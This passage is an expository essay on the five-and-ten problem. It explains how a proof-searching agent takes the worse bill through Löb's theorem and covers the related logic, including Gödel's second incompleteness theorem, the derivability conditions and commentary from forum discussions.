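# Why a proof-searching agent cannot infer that it takes the ten from a proof that the ten pays ten

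## What does the agent do, and what puzzle does it raise?

The five-and-ten problem is a toy problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. A computer program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the amount of money it gets matters. The program has access to its own source code and that of the world around it, and it chooses by searching for mathematical proofs about what follows from each choice. It should clearly take the ten, but a reasonable-looking program of this kind takes the five because of a valid proof.

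### The two programs

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set the problem out as a pair of short programs. Write A for the agent's action and U for the utility that the universe program returns. The universe is the simpler of the two:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The first line runs the agent and returns 10 if the agent's answer is 10. Otherwise, the second line returns 5 if the answer is 5. So the agent receives the face value of whichever bill it takes.

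```
A():
    for a limited time, look for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The arrow stands for "if … then". Three values for x and three for y make nine sentences of this form, and x is greater than y in three of them: x = 5 with y = 0, x = 10 with y = 0, and x = 10 with y = 5. A proof of any of these three looks like a proof that the five is worth more than the ten, so if the agent finds one, it takes the five. If it finds none before time runs out, it takes the ten.

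The program returns 5 only if it finds the proof it searches for, and otherwise it returns 10. A proof that the ten is better has no effect, because no line of the program tests whether y is greater than x. "Default agent" is a convenient name for the program because it returns 10 by default.

A theorem of mathematical logic due to Martin Löb guarantees that the agent takes the five if its search runs long enough. This is puzzling because, as Demski and Garrabrant remark, one would expect the search to find no proof and the agent to take the ten by default.

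### Why a program would look for proofs about itself

A simpler method would be to run the universe program twice, once with 5 in place of A() and once with 10, and keep the action with the larger result. This works for this universe, but it assumes that somebody has already marked the places where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins.

Demski and Garrabrant make the point with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and he chooses well by finding the input with the best output. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so she has no such function to feed inputs to, and her action is one more fact about that environment. If she knows enough about how she works, she can work out her action like any other fact, and then it becomes unclear what she means by asking what would happen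 if she did something else.

Proof-searching agents began as an attempt to give Emmy a procedure. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010), a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a deterministic program agent() that sits inside a deterministic program world() and can read the source code of both. agent() searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that if agent() returns a certain action then world() returns a certain utility. It then takes the action paired with the largest utility it has found.

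Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing a thousand. When the prediction is modelled as a call to agent(), it is easy to prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the program takes one box.

Substitution would manage that too if it replaced both calls to agent(). *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) gives a variant where substitution fails. The predictor runs a different program, agent2(), which always computes the same answer as agent() but need not resemble it. Replacing the visible call to agent() then leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes seems to gain an extra thousand dollars with no loss. A proof search can recover the right dependence by proving that the two programs agree. Nesov thought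 the agent should infer how the outcome depends on it, rather than be given that dependence as part of the problem. The world program has no parameters, so its output is already fixed, and the agent reasons about that output through statements about the agent's own output.

Both men were building on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. To get from "my program returns this" to "the world turns out like that", Dai's agent relies on a "mathematical intuition module", which he left unspecified. A proof search is one concrete way to implement it.

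Slepnev's agent compares all the outcomes it can prove, whereas the default agent has a fallback. The fallback design descends from the "meliorizer" in Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013). A meliorizer takes a built-in action unless it finds, within a time limit, a proof that a particular other action does better. The motive was practical, since a realistic agent can seldom find the best available action, let alone prove it best. With the ten as the built-in action and the five as the alternative, the meliorizer is essentially the default agent. So the program is not entirely a straw man. In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the blog version of the same passage, Demski says somebody once seriously proposed something like it.

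The two are interested in this confusion because it arises even when every fact about the world is available and the agent only has to pick the larger sum of money. They do not expect anyone to build real machines that work like this agent.

### How arithmetic can talk about a program

A formal proof system has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can do it. To search for proofs, the agent just goes through all possible texts in order of length and keeps those that are proofs.

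The agent searches for proofs in a formal system, T. T is usually Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. T can also be a stronger system, as long as a program can list its axioms. Otherwise, no program could tell a proof from a non-proof.

PA's sentences are only about whole numbers, but the agent needs sentences about what programs do, so text and lists must be coded as numbers. A fixed scheme can assign a number to any string of symbols, and so to any text. Lists of numbers take a little more work, and *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?* explains the standard method. Two numbers x and y can represent a list of any length, with the entries read off as remainders. The first entry is the remainder when x is divided by 1 + y, the second is the remainder when x is divided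 by 1 + 2y, and so on. For example, x = 115 and y = 10 represent the list "5, 10", because dividing 115 by 11 leaves 5 and dividing it by 21 leaves 10.

A program's run is also a list, made up of the machine's successive states, so a number can code it. "The agent program returns 5" then becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a run of this program ending in the output 5. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) sketches a proof that PA can represent every computable function.

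The same move turns statements about proofs into arithmetic. A proof in T is a finite text, and a computation can check it, so "T proves X" becomes the claim that some number codes a proof of X in T. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* writes this with a predicate Prov, applied to the code number of X. A shorter notation is □X. Because □X is a sentence in T's own language, T might prove or refute it, like any other sentence about numbers.

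One piece is still missing. The agent has to look for proofs about A, and A is the output of the very program that is doing the looking. The program's text must somehow contain a description of that whole text, which sounds as if it could never end. Programmers have a way round this called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is a line of Python that prints itself exactly:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
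```

The variable s holds a template with a blank marked %r. The final command fills the blank with a quotation of the template, and the completed text is the entire line. The program stores only a template of itself and computes the rest, so there is no infinite regress. An agent can do the same and, instead of printing the result, use it to build the sentence "the program with this source code returns 5". The agent and the universe can refer to each other in the same way.

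### If-sentences about a bill the agent leaves on the table

The arrow in the agent's search is the material conditional, the standard "if … then" of mathematical logic. "P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Conditionals in everyday English work differently. Suppose a woman took the five from an honest host. "If she had taken the ten, she would have got nothing" sounds false, but the material conditional "she took the ten → she got nothing" is true because she did not take the ten.

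Since the universe pays face value, there are just two possible situations, and the truth of each conditional can be read straight off them:

| Sentence | Agent takes 5, U = 5 | Agent takes 10, U = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A=5 → U=5 | true | true, because A is not 5 |
| A=5 → U=0 | false | true, because A is not 5 |
| A=10 → U=10 | true, because A is not 10 | true |
| A=10 → U=0 | true, because A is not 10 | false |

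Two of these are true in both columns, and T proves both. The proof for the ten is short. Suppose A = 10. The first line of the universe program tests whether A() = 10, the test succeeds, and the program returns 10, so U = 10. Hence A=10 → U=10. For the five, suppose A = 5. Then A is not 10, the first test fails, the second succeeds, and U = 5. Neither argument looks inside the agent. Whatever the agent's code may be, T proves

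(A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=10),

which is exactly what a sensible person would say about the two bills. The default agent's search can easily turn up this proof. It has x = 5 and y = 10, so it fails the test x > y, and the program carries on searching.

The bottom row of the table is the dangerous one. T already proves A=10 → U=10. If A=10 → U=0 also holds, then A cannot be 10, since U would have to be both 10 and 0. Conversely, if A is not 10, then A=10 → U=0 holds automatically. So in this universe, T can prove that "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is equivalent to "the agent does not take the ten." The first sentence is not about the value of the bill. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like this a "spurious proof" when it leads an agent to pass over an action. The proof is valid, but the bad outcome follows only because the agent does not take the action.

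The table also shows which of the three sentences that trigger the five could ever be true. If the agent takes the ten, U is 10, so y would have to be 10, and no allowed x is greater than that. All three are false. If it takes the five, x has to be 5, which leaves a single candidate:

(A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0).

This sentence is true if and only if the agent takes the five.

Switching from logic to probability does not obviously help. A probabilistic agent usually predicts what an action leads to by calculating the probability of the outcome given the action. If the agent is certain not to take the action, that calculation divides zero by zero, so the agent gets no answer about the untaken bill, whereas a logical agent can get any answer.

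### The question in the comments

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* mentions learning to distinguish rigorously between a sentence, its truth, its quotation and a proof of it. For the five-and-ten problem, we need to distinguish whether a sentence X is true, whether T proves X, and whether the agent finds a proof of X and acts on it. That T proves X is a fact about what follows from certain axioms, and it guarantees that X is true only if T is sound, meaning that everything T proves is true. The agent acts on a proof of X only if it finds the proof before time runs out and its program responds to X. A=10 → U=10 is true and T proves it, but this never leads the default agent to take the ten.

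In 2019 or 2020, a reader named Eigil Rischel commented on the *Decision Theory* post with a question that applies to all three. The agent takes the five if T proves the sentence "(A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0)". The first part is then true because the universe pays 5, and the second is true because the agent did not take the ten. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem says that if T can prove that a sentence is true whenever it is provable, then T proves the sentence. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

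Now swap the bills and consider

(A=5 → U=0) and (A=10 → U=10).

If T proves this, Rischel reasoned, then it is true "for the dual reason": the agent takes the ten, the universe pays 10, and the claim about the five holds because the agent does not take the five. (The comment as posted has A=10 in both halves, evidently a slip.) By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence too, so the agent takes the ten. But the program returns only one value. Rischel first suspected that the whole system had to be inconsistent, perhaps because the argument assumes the agent has too much ability to reason about itself.

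A commenter called Gurkenglas answered that the first step follows from how the program works, because the agent is built to take the five if it finds a proof in favour of the five. It could not also be built to take the ten if it finds a proof in favour of the ten, because if it found both proofs it would have to return both numbers. Gurkenglas noted that this would be false, which is worse than an inconsistency in the proof system.

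Rischel replied that he now understood: "It's not provable that Provable(A=10⇒U=10) implies A=10." He added that the implication seems like it should be provable, but the obvious argument for it assumes that the proof system is consistent, "[w]hich may be true, but is not provable."

Rischel began with a question about a pair of conditionals, one for each bill, but ended with an answer about a single conditional for the ten, which T proves from the universe program alone. How a proof of the pair would affect the agent is a separate question from how a proof of the single conditional affects it.

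Another commenter, Jozdien, later asked why the agent favours the five. Demski replied that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code, which looks for a proof favouring the five before looking for one favouring the ten, and that the agent would take the ten if the order were reversed. The program as printed, however, has no second search. It takes the ten if the first search finds nothing, so Demski's explanation fits a slightly different agent from the one Rischel was asking about.

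## What do Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem say, and why do they hold?

Rischel's puzzle starts from Löb's theorem, and its answer depends on Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. P stands for any sentence in T's language.

- **Löb's theorem:** if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.
- **Gödel's second theorem:** if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

Both theorems hold for PA and for every stronger system whose axioms a program can list. Gödel announced his in 1931 with a proof sketch, and Löb published his in 1955. Each follows from the other in a few lines. The proofs of both use three facts about provability and a method for building sentences that refer to themselves.

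### The three derivability conditions

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Whenever X has a proof, T can prove that it has one. | If T proves X, then T proves □X. |
| Combining | T proves that if X → Y and X both have proofs, then so does Y. | T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). |
| Internal checking | T proves that if X has a proof, then so does the sentence □X. | T proves □X → □□X. |

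Logicians call these the derivability conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a more awkward set in 1939, in the first detailed proof of Gödel's second theorem. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) kept four of their conditions and added internal checking as a fifth. *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) points out that Löb's proof needs only the three in the table.

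Checking holds for PA because PA can prove the result of any computation that ends. If some number n codes a proof of X, testing whether it does is such a computation. So PA proves "n codes a proof of X", and therefore also proves □X, the statement that some number codes a proof of X.

To combine a proof of X → Y with a proof of X, we write one after the other and add Y as the last line. The result is a proof of Y. PA can describe this operation on texts and prove that it always works.

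Internal checking is harder to prove, because PA itself has to prove in general what the argument for checking established from outside. It is plausible because □X is itself a claim that some number passes a mechanical test. Löb derived the condition from a result of Hilbert and Bernays about such tests. If f is a computable function of the right kind, the system proves that whenever f(x) = 0, the equation f(x) = 0 has a proof. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the logic textbook that supplied the predicate Prov, estimates that the full argument takes about a dozen tedious pages and refers the reader to George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (1993).

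Checking starts from an actual proof of X. This makes it different from the sentence X → □X, "if X is true, then T proves X", which can fail because a true sentence may have no proof in T.

### Building a sentence about itself

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". The diagonal lemma guarantees that there is one. The trick is the same as in the line of Python that prints itself, with a formula in place of the program. Start from this template, in which x is a blank:

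If T proves the result of putting the number x into formula number x, then P.

The coding scheme gives the template a number. Real code numbers are enormous, but suppose it is 4711. Put 4711 into the blank and call the new sentence L:

If T proves the result of putting the number 4711 into formula number 4711, then P.

Formula number 4711 is the template, and putting 4711 into the template produces L. So the sentence whose provability L mentions is L. The substitution is a calculation, and T can carry it out. T therefore proves

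L ↔ (□L → P),

where the double arrow means "if and only if".

For any formula C(x) with one blank, the method gives a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ C(d), where d is the code number of D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the construction in symbols. The lemma provides an equivalence that T can prove, but the two sides need not mean the same thing. The encyclopedia's main entry warns that the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property C suggests too much. The proofs below use only the equivalence.

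### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's paper ends with an argument in ordinary language that has the same structure as his proof. The textbook version uses Santa Claus. Let B be the sentence "If B is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose that B is true. Then what B claims holds, and since B is true by supposition, Santa Claus exists. This shows, without assuming B, that if B is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what B claims. So B is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

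This is Curry's paradox, and the same argument would prove any sentence. The proof of Löb's theorem replaces "is true" with "has a proof in T". We can always conclude that Santa Claus exists from "it is true that Santa Claus exists", but we can conclude it from "T proves that Santa Claus exists" only if we already have the conditional □P → P, where P is "Santa Claus exists". Löb's theorem takes this conditional as its hypothesis.

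So suppose that T proves □P → P, and let L be the sentence from the diagonal lemma.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → P) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | line 2, checking |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | line 3, combining |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | line 4, combining |
| 6 | □L → □□L | internal checking |
| 7 | □L → □P | lines 5 and 6 |
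| **8** | **□P → P** | **the hypothesis** |
| 9 | □L → P | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | line 9 and the other half of line 1 |
| 11 | □L | line 10, checking |
| 12 | P | lines 9 and 11 |

To see why line 7 holds, suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → P, because T proves that L implies it. T also proves □L, because L has a proof that T can check. From these two, T proves P.

The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 8. Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence P, including false ones, and without line 8 the argument would stop at □L → □P. The twelve-line proof does not assume that T is consistent or sound.

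According to a page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, anyone trying to prove P in T may assume that P has a proof in T. If P can be derived from that assumption in T, then T proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem T proves P without the assumption.

T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form

□(□P → P) → □P.

Call this sentence S. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show that T proves □S → S. Assume □S and □(□P → P). We need to derive □P. Internal checking gives □□(□P → P) from the second assumption. Together with □S, this gives □□P, which together with □(□P → P) gives □P.

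The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a logic called GL, which consists of ordinary propositional logic, the checking and combining conditions, and the sentence S for every P. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL yields every general law about provability in PA that one can write with □ and the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then".

### Which conditionals □P → P does T prove?

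Together, the sentences □P → P for all P amount to the claim that T is sound, so if T is sound, they are all true. But by Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it also proves P. A consistent T does not prove every P, so it cannot prove all of these sentences, however strong it is.

In those cases the conditional is trivial to prove. A material conditional is true whenever its second part is true, so once T has proved P, it can prove "if Q, then P" for any Q. For example, T proves "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4.

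If T is consistent, it does not prove the false sentence 0 = 1, so the conditional □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is true because its first part is false. But T cannot prove this conditional, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove 0 = 1. The same holds for every sentence P that T does not prove, whether P is true or false, and if T is sound, this includes every false P.

To apply Löb's theorem to a particular P, we need a proof in T of □P → P. General confidence in T does not supply that proof, so the theorem does not let us move from □P to P whenever we like. For the default agent's five, the proof has to come from the agent's own code, which makes the agent act when it finds certain proofs.

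### From Löb's theorem to Gödel's second theorem and back

Let ⊥ be some fixed contradiction, say 0 = 1. Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥, "T does not prove ⊥". In propositional logic, "not X" is equivalent to "X → ⊥", since each is true exactly when X is false. Con(T) is therefore equivalent to

□⊥ → ⊥,

which is just □P → P with ⊥ for P. Suppose T proves Con(T). Then it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent. Hence a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

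In a 1933 note quoted by Halbach and Visser, Gödel observed that no formal system containing arithmetic can prove □P → P for every sentence P, because taking P to be a contradiction would give a proof of the system's own consistency. Löb showed much later that T cannot prove □P → P for any sentence P that T does not prove.

Conversely, we can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □P → P, and let T′ be T with ¬P as an extra axiom.

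1. T′ proves ¬P, and it proves □P → P because T does. So T′ proves ¬□P: "T does not prove P".
2. If T′ proved a contradiction, then T would prove that ¬P leads to a contradiction, and so T would prove P. This is a simple fact about rearranging proofs, which T′ can prove.
3. From steps 1 and 2, T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, applied to T′, T′ is inconsistent.
5. By the fact in step 2, T proves P.

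The whole argument uses the fact that T fails to prove P exactly when T + ¬P is consistent. If T proved □P → P without proving P, then T + ¬P would be a consistent system that proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

Gödel's second theorem limits what T can prove about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that it leaves open whether people can establish T's consistency by some other convincing argument, and for many systems they can. A proof of Con(T) inside T would give little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency, as the textbook chapter notes. The theorem also requires □ to meet the derivability conditions, which some unusual ways of writing "provable" do not.

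Since T proves the internal form of Löb's theorem, it also proves an internal form of Gödel's. Put ⊥ for P in □(□P → P) → □P and the result is

□Con(T) → □⊥.

So T can prove that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. But if T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

### Henkin's sentence and Gödel's sentence

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H. Loosely, H means "I am provable". In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether such a sentence is provable. The answer is hard to guess, because H is true if T proves it and false otherwise, and neither possibility looks absurd.

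Halbach and Visser recount that Georg Kreisel answered Henkin's question in 1953 by saying that it depends on which formula one uses for "provable". Kreisel built one formula for which T proves the self-referring sentence, and another for which T refutes it. Henkin objected in a review that neither formula really expressed provability. One of them, for example, expressed "a is provable or a equals q", which picks out the same numbers as "a is provable" but is a different claim.

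Löb then answered the question for the standard formula. Because T proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with H in place of P. So T proves H. An earlier version of Löb's paper treated only Henkin's sentence, and the referee suggested the general theorem. Years later, Henkin told Visser that he had been the referee.

Gödel constructed a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G, so G in effect means "I am not provable in T." He used it to prove his first incompleteness theorem, that any consistent system with enough arithmetic has sentences that can't be proved or refuted in it. We can show in four lines that T also proves G ↔ Con(T).

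| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □G → □⊥ | If T proves G, it proves □G by checking. It also proves ¬□G, because G implies it. That is a contradiction. |
| 2 | □⊥ → □G | Everything follows from a contradiction. |
| 3 | ¬□G ↔ ¬□⊥ | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | G ↔ Con(T) | line 3, with G ↔ ¬□G |

The reasoning behind line 1 has to be available inside T, and internal checking ensures that it is. Line 1 is line 7 of Löb's proof with ⊥ in place of P. This substitution makes L equivalent to "if T proves L, then ⊥", which means "T does not prove L", so L is a Gödel sentence.

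Gödel derived his second theorem from this equivalence. If T proved Con(T), it would prove G. That proof of G can be checked in T, so T would prove □G. But T would also prove ¬□G, which follows from G, so T would be inconsistent.

Every Henkin sentence is provable, so T proves it equivalent to 0 = 0. Every Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con(T). Neither 0 = 0 nor Con(T) refers to itself. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that any sentence of this sort that refers to itself only inside a □ is equivalent to one that does not refer to itself.

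If T is consistent, then G is true and T does not prove it. Consistency alone does not rule out that T refutes G, which would mean proving □⊥, "T proves a contradiction". A sound T never proves □⊥, because □⊥ is false.

### Why T can show that a proof exists but not that none does

A program could search for a proof of X text by text, as the agent does, but with no time limit. If a proof exists, the program eventually finds it and stops. T can prove that this text is a proof of X, so whenever □X is true, T proves □X.

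If there is no proof, the program runs forever, because at any point it has ruled out only finitely many texts and longer ones remain. For any given number n, T can prove "n does not code a proof of X". It can also prove that no text up to a given length is a proof of X, since there are only finitely many such texts. But "T does not prove X" is a claim about all numbers, and no finite list of tests covers them all.

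PA can prove every numerical instance of a statement without proving that the statement holds for all x. The encyclopedia entry on provability logic gives the example "x does not code a proof of ⊥". If PA is consistent, it proves this for each particular number, but it does not prove the universal statement, which is Con(PA).

If T is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence X has no proof in T, even though mathematicians often prove other claims about all numbers by a general argument instead of testing cases. A contradiction implies everything, so T proves □⊥ → □X. The contrapositive is ¬□X → ¬□⊥, or "if T does not prove X, then T is consistent". If T proved ¬□X, it would therefore also prove Con(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent T.

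If X is 2 + 2 = 5, then T refutes X but does not prove "T does not prove X". An inconsistent T would prove every sentence, including X, so to prove that it has no proof of X, T would have to prove its own consistency.

We can't fill the gap with the principle ¬□X → □¬□X, "if X has no proof, then T proves that it has none". It mirrors internal checking, but it fails for every consistent T. The textbook chapter sets its consequences as an exercise. If X is ⊥, the principle becomes Con(T) → □Con(T). We already have □Con(T) → □⊥. Together they give ¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is true only if □⊥ is true, meaning that T is inconsistent.

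Because a consistent T cannot prove Con(T), we can add the false axiom □⊥, "T proves a contradiction", to T without creating a contradiction. If the addition did create one, T would prove ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). The enlarged system proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥ in T, but for each particular number, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof.

This is possible because the axioms of T fit both the ordinary whole numbers and larger structures, called non-standard models, which contain extra elements after all the ordinary numbers. In some of these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of ⊥", although no actual text corresponds to it. The enlarged system is therefore consistent but not sound. It also proves its own inconsistency, because any proof in T is also a proof in the enlarged system.

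## How does the agent come to prove that it takes the five?

The default agent takes the five if T proves any of three sentences, and only one of them can be true:

(A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0).

Call this sentence P. It is true exactly when the agent takes the five, but T can prove it without first working out what the agent does. By Löb's theorem, T only has to prove □P → P, "if P has a proof, then P is true", and this follows from the definitions of the two programs.

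### The proof, line by line

The agent as printed stops searching after a limited time. An agent with no search limit is easier to start with, but an endless loop is a bad model of one. A program that searched forever would never reach its last line, so it could never return 10. T could prove this from the code, and A=10 → U=0 would follow trivially. The agent would then find P and take the five without any need for Löb's theorem.

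Suppose instead that the agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether T proves any given sentence. The agent asks about its three sentences, takes the five if any answer is yes, and otherwise takes the ten. No real computer could run this agent, but T can prove statements about it, because "T proves X" is an ordinary arithmetical sentence.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
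|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → A=5 | the agent's code |
| 2 | A=5 → U=5 | the universe's code |
| 3 | A=5 → (A=10 → U=0) | if A is 5, then A is not 10 |
| 4 | A=5 → P | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □P → P | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | P | line 5, Löb's theorem |
| 7 | □P | line 6, checking |
| 8 | A=5 | lines 1 and 7 |

Because T proves P at line 6, the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the five. According to line 8, T also correctly predicts this.

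Lines 1 to 5 prove only a conditional, so the argument does not assume a proof of P in order to get one, though it seems to. Replacing line 6 with the twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem, including its sentence L, would give an ordinary finite proof in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.

None of the eight lines relies on T being consistent. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including P, so the agent would still take the five. Demski and Garrabrant call the error stable because reasoning for longer doesn't correct it and only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

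The proof also does not assume that the agent chooses well. It relies instead on line 1, which describes how the program responds to a proof of P. *5-and-10*, a forum wiki entry, gives a looser version of the problem in which the agent reasons that it is a money-optimizer, so if it chose the five, five dollars would have to be more than ten. The entry says that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it may deduce about itself.

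### The agent's code as a Henkin sentence

For this universe there is a shorter route to the same result. T proves A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=10 from the universe's code, and it proves from the agent's code that A is either 5 or 10. With these facts, T can reduce each of the nine sentences in the agent's search, "(A=5 → U=x) and (A=10 → U=y)", to something simpler:

| | y = 0 | y = 5 | y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
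| **x = 0** | ⊥ | ⊥ | A=10 |
| **x = 5** | A=5 | A=5 | always true |
| **x = 10** | ⊥ | ⊥ | A=10 |

Take x = 10 and y = 0. Since the five pays 5, A=5 → U=10 can hold only if A is not 5. Since the ten pays 10, A=10 → U=0 can hold only if A is not 10. But A is either 5 or 10, so the whole sentence is a contradiction.

The agent takes the five if T proves a sentence with x greater than y. There are three of these: P, which reduces to A=5, and two contradictions. By checking and combining, T can swap equivalent sentences inside a □, so it proves

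A=5 ↔ (□(A=5) or □⊥).

If T proves a contradiction, it also proves A=5, so the last part adds nothing. What remains is

A=5 ↔ □(A=5).

A=5 is a Henkin sentence, meaning that T proves it equivalent to its own provability. Löb showed that T proves every such sentence, so T proves A=5.

Löb's theorem shows that T proves A=5, so the agent takes the five. The equivalence and the agent's code don't establish this on their own, because both are also consistent with the search finding no proof of A=5 and the agent falling back on the ten. Most people expect that outcome when they first read the program.

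The reduced form does not involve money. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* (Tofly, 2019), a forum post, makes the same simplification with an agent that can either drink coffee (utility 1) or kill itself (utility −100). The agent's rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. By Löb's theorem, it kills itself. The mistake is easy to see here, since a proof that you will do something is no reason to do it. The five-and-ten program makes the same mistake, but it is harder to see because the code appears to compare two sums of money.

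### Is there anything wrong with this agent?

Ian Televan, commenting on Demski and Garrabrant's post, agreed that the program might return 5 but did not see why that was a problem. The program never computes which action has the highest utility. It returns 5 under one condition and 10 otherwise, so he did not consider its failure to return the best action a malfunction.

Televan listed the consistent combinations of x, y, action and utility to argue that the agent takes the five. He found four, and only one had x greater than y. But the program searches for proofs, and consistency alone doesn't determine which of the four combinations is correct, since the agent takes the ten in the other three.

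His objection does not depend on that count, however. Demski replied that nobody had asked the agent to compute a maximum. That would require a function from actions to scores, and the problem does not include one. The agent is supposed to do well, but it takes the five when the ten is better. The example matters because someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might write such a program by accident.

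Televan is right that the program runs exactly as written, but the fault is in its design. The rule "take the ten unless you can prove that the five is better" sounds cautious, and the agent follows it exactly if "better" means what the material conditionals express.

Televan then said that when he makes such a choice himself, he imagines taking each option while staying "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never take the worse one. Demski thought many people would recognize this, and said the difficulty was formalizing the blindness so that it reliably gives good results.

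For this particular problem, Televan suggested also considering the program with its two outputs reversed, and keeping only the values of x and y that fit both versions. This leaves x = 5 and y = 10, because the sentence with these values is the only one in the table that is true whichever bill the agent takes. Demski answered that an agent that thought only about its environment, and ignored what it knew of its own source code, would not have the problem. The aim was to find a way of choosing that does not need such a boundary between agent and world. Televan was unsure whether his method would generalize.

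### What favours the five?

The Löbian proof works for the five but not for the ten, although the only difference between the two bills in the universe is the amount. Demski traced this asymmetry to the agent's source code, and we can test his explanation by changing the payoffs and the code separately.

The agent would take the five however much the ten-dollar bill was worth. If it were worth a million, A=10 → U=0 would still hold only if the agent did not take the ten, so P would still be equivalent to A=5 and the same eight lines would be valid.

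The default agent takes the five whenever the five pays more than the worst outcome on its list of utilities. Suppose the five pays nothing, while the ten still pays 10. A true sentence that favoured the five would need x = 0 and a smaller y, but the list contains nothing below 0. All three sentences that lead to the five then become contradictions, so the agent takes the ten as long as T is consistent. If we add −1 to the list, the agent takes the five again, because "(A=5 → U=0) and (A=10 → U=−1)" is equivalent to A=5.

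Suppose the payoffs stay the same but the code is reversed, so that the program takes the ten if it finds a proof with y greater than x, and otherwise takes the five. The sentence with the actual payoffs, x = 5 and y = 10, passes this test, so the agent takes the ten for a good reason. But if the payoffs are also swapped, so that the ten pays 5 and the five pays 10, the original problem returns with the names exchanged, and the agent takes the ten and gets 5. In both designs, a spurious proof can lead only to the action that the program takes when its search succeeds, never to the fallback.

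The agent Demski had in mind has two tests. It looks first for a proof favouring the five, then for one favouring the ten. It also takes the five, by the same eight lines, because success in the first test settles the action before the second can run. If the order is reversed, it takes the ten, though in this universe the honest proof is enough without Löb's theorem.

### Slepnev's proof generator

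The Löbian argument for the worse action is older than the default agent. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev (2012, posting as cousin_it) credits Fallenstein with first noticing the threat it poses to agents based on updateless decision theory (UDT). In Slepnev's example, the proof search is separate from the agent, which receives a proof as input, checks it, and acts on it only if it is valid and shows that some action is best.

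A proof that the agent is to read would have to contain statements about what the agent does when given that very proof, and no text is long enough to contain itself. So Slepnev introduced a program Q that produces the proof. The text of Q is short, and the proof can refer to "the output of Q" instead of quoting itself. Here there are two actions, 1 and 2, and action 1 is the worse:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
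    otherwise:     return 10

A(p):
    if p is a valid proof of a sentence of the form
        (A(Q()) = a → U() = u) and (A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u):
        return a
    otherwise: choose in some other way
```

The form of sentence that the agent accepts is stricter than a comparison of two guesses. It states that action a yields u and that nothing else yields more. Now let X be the sentence of this form for action 1:

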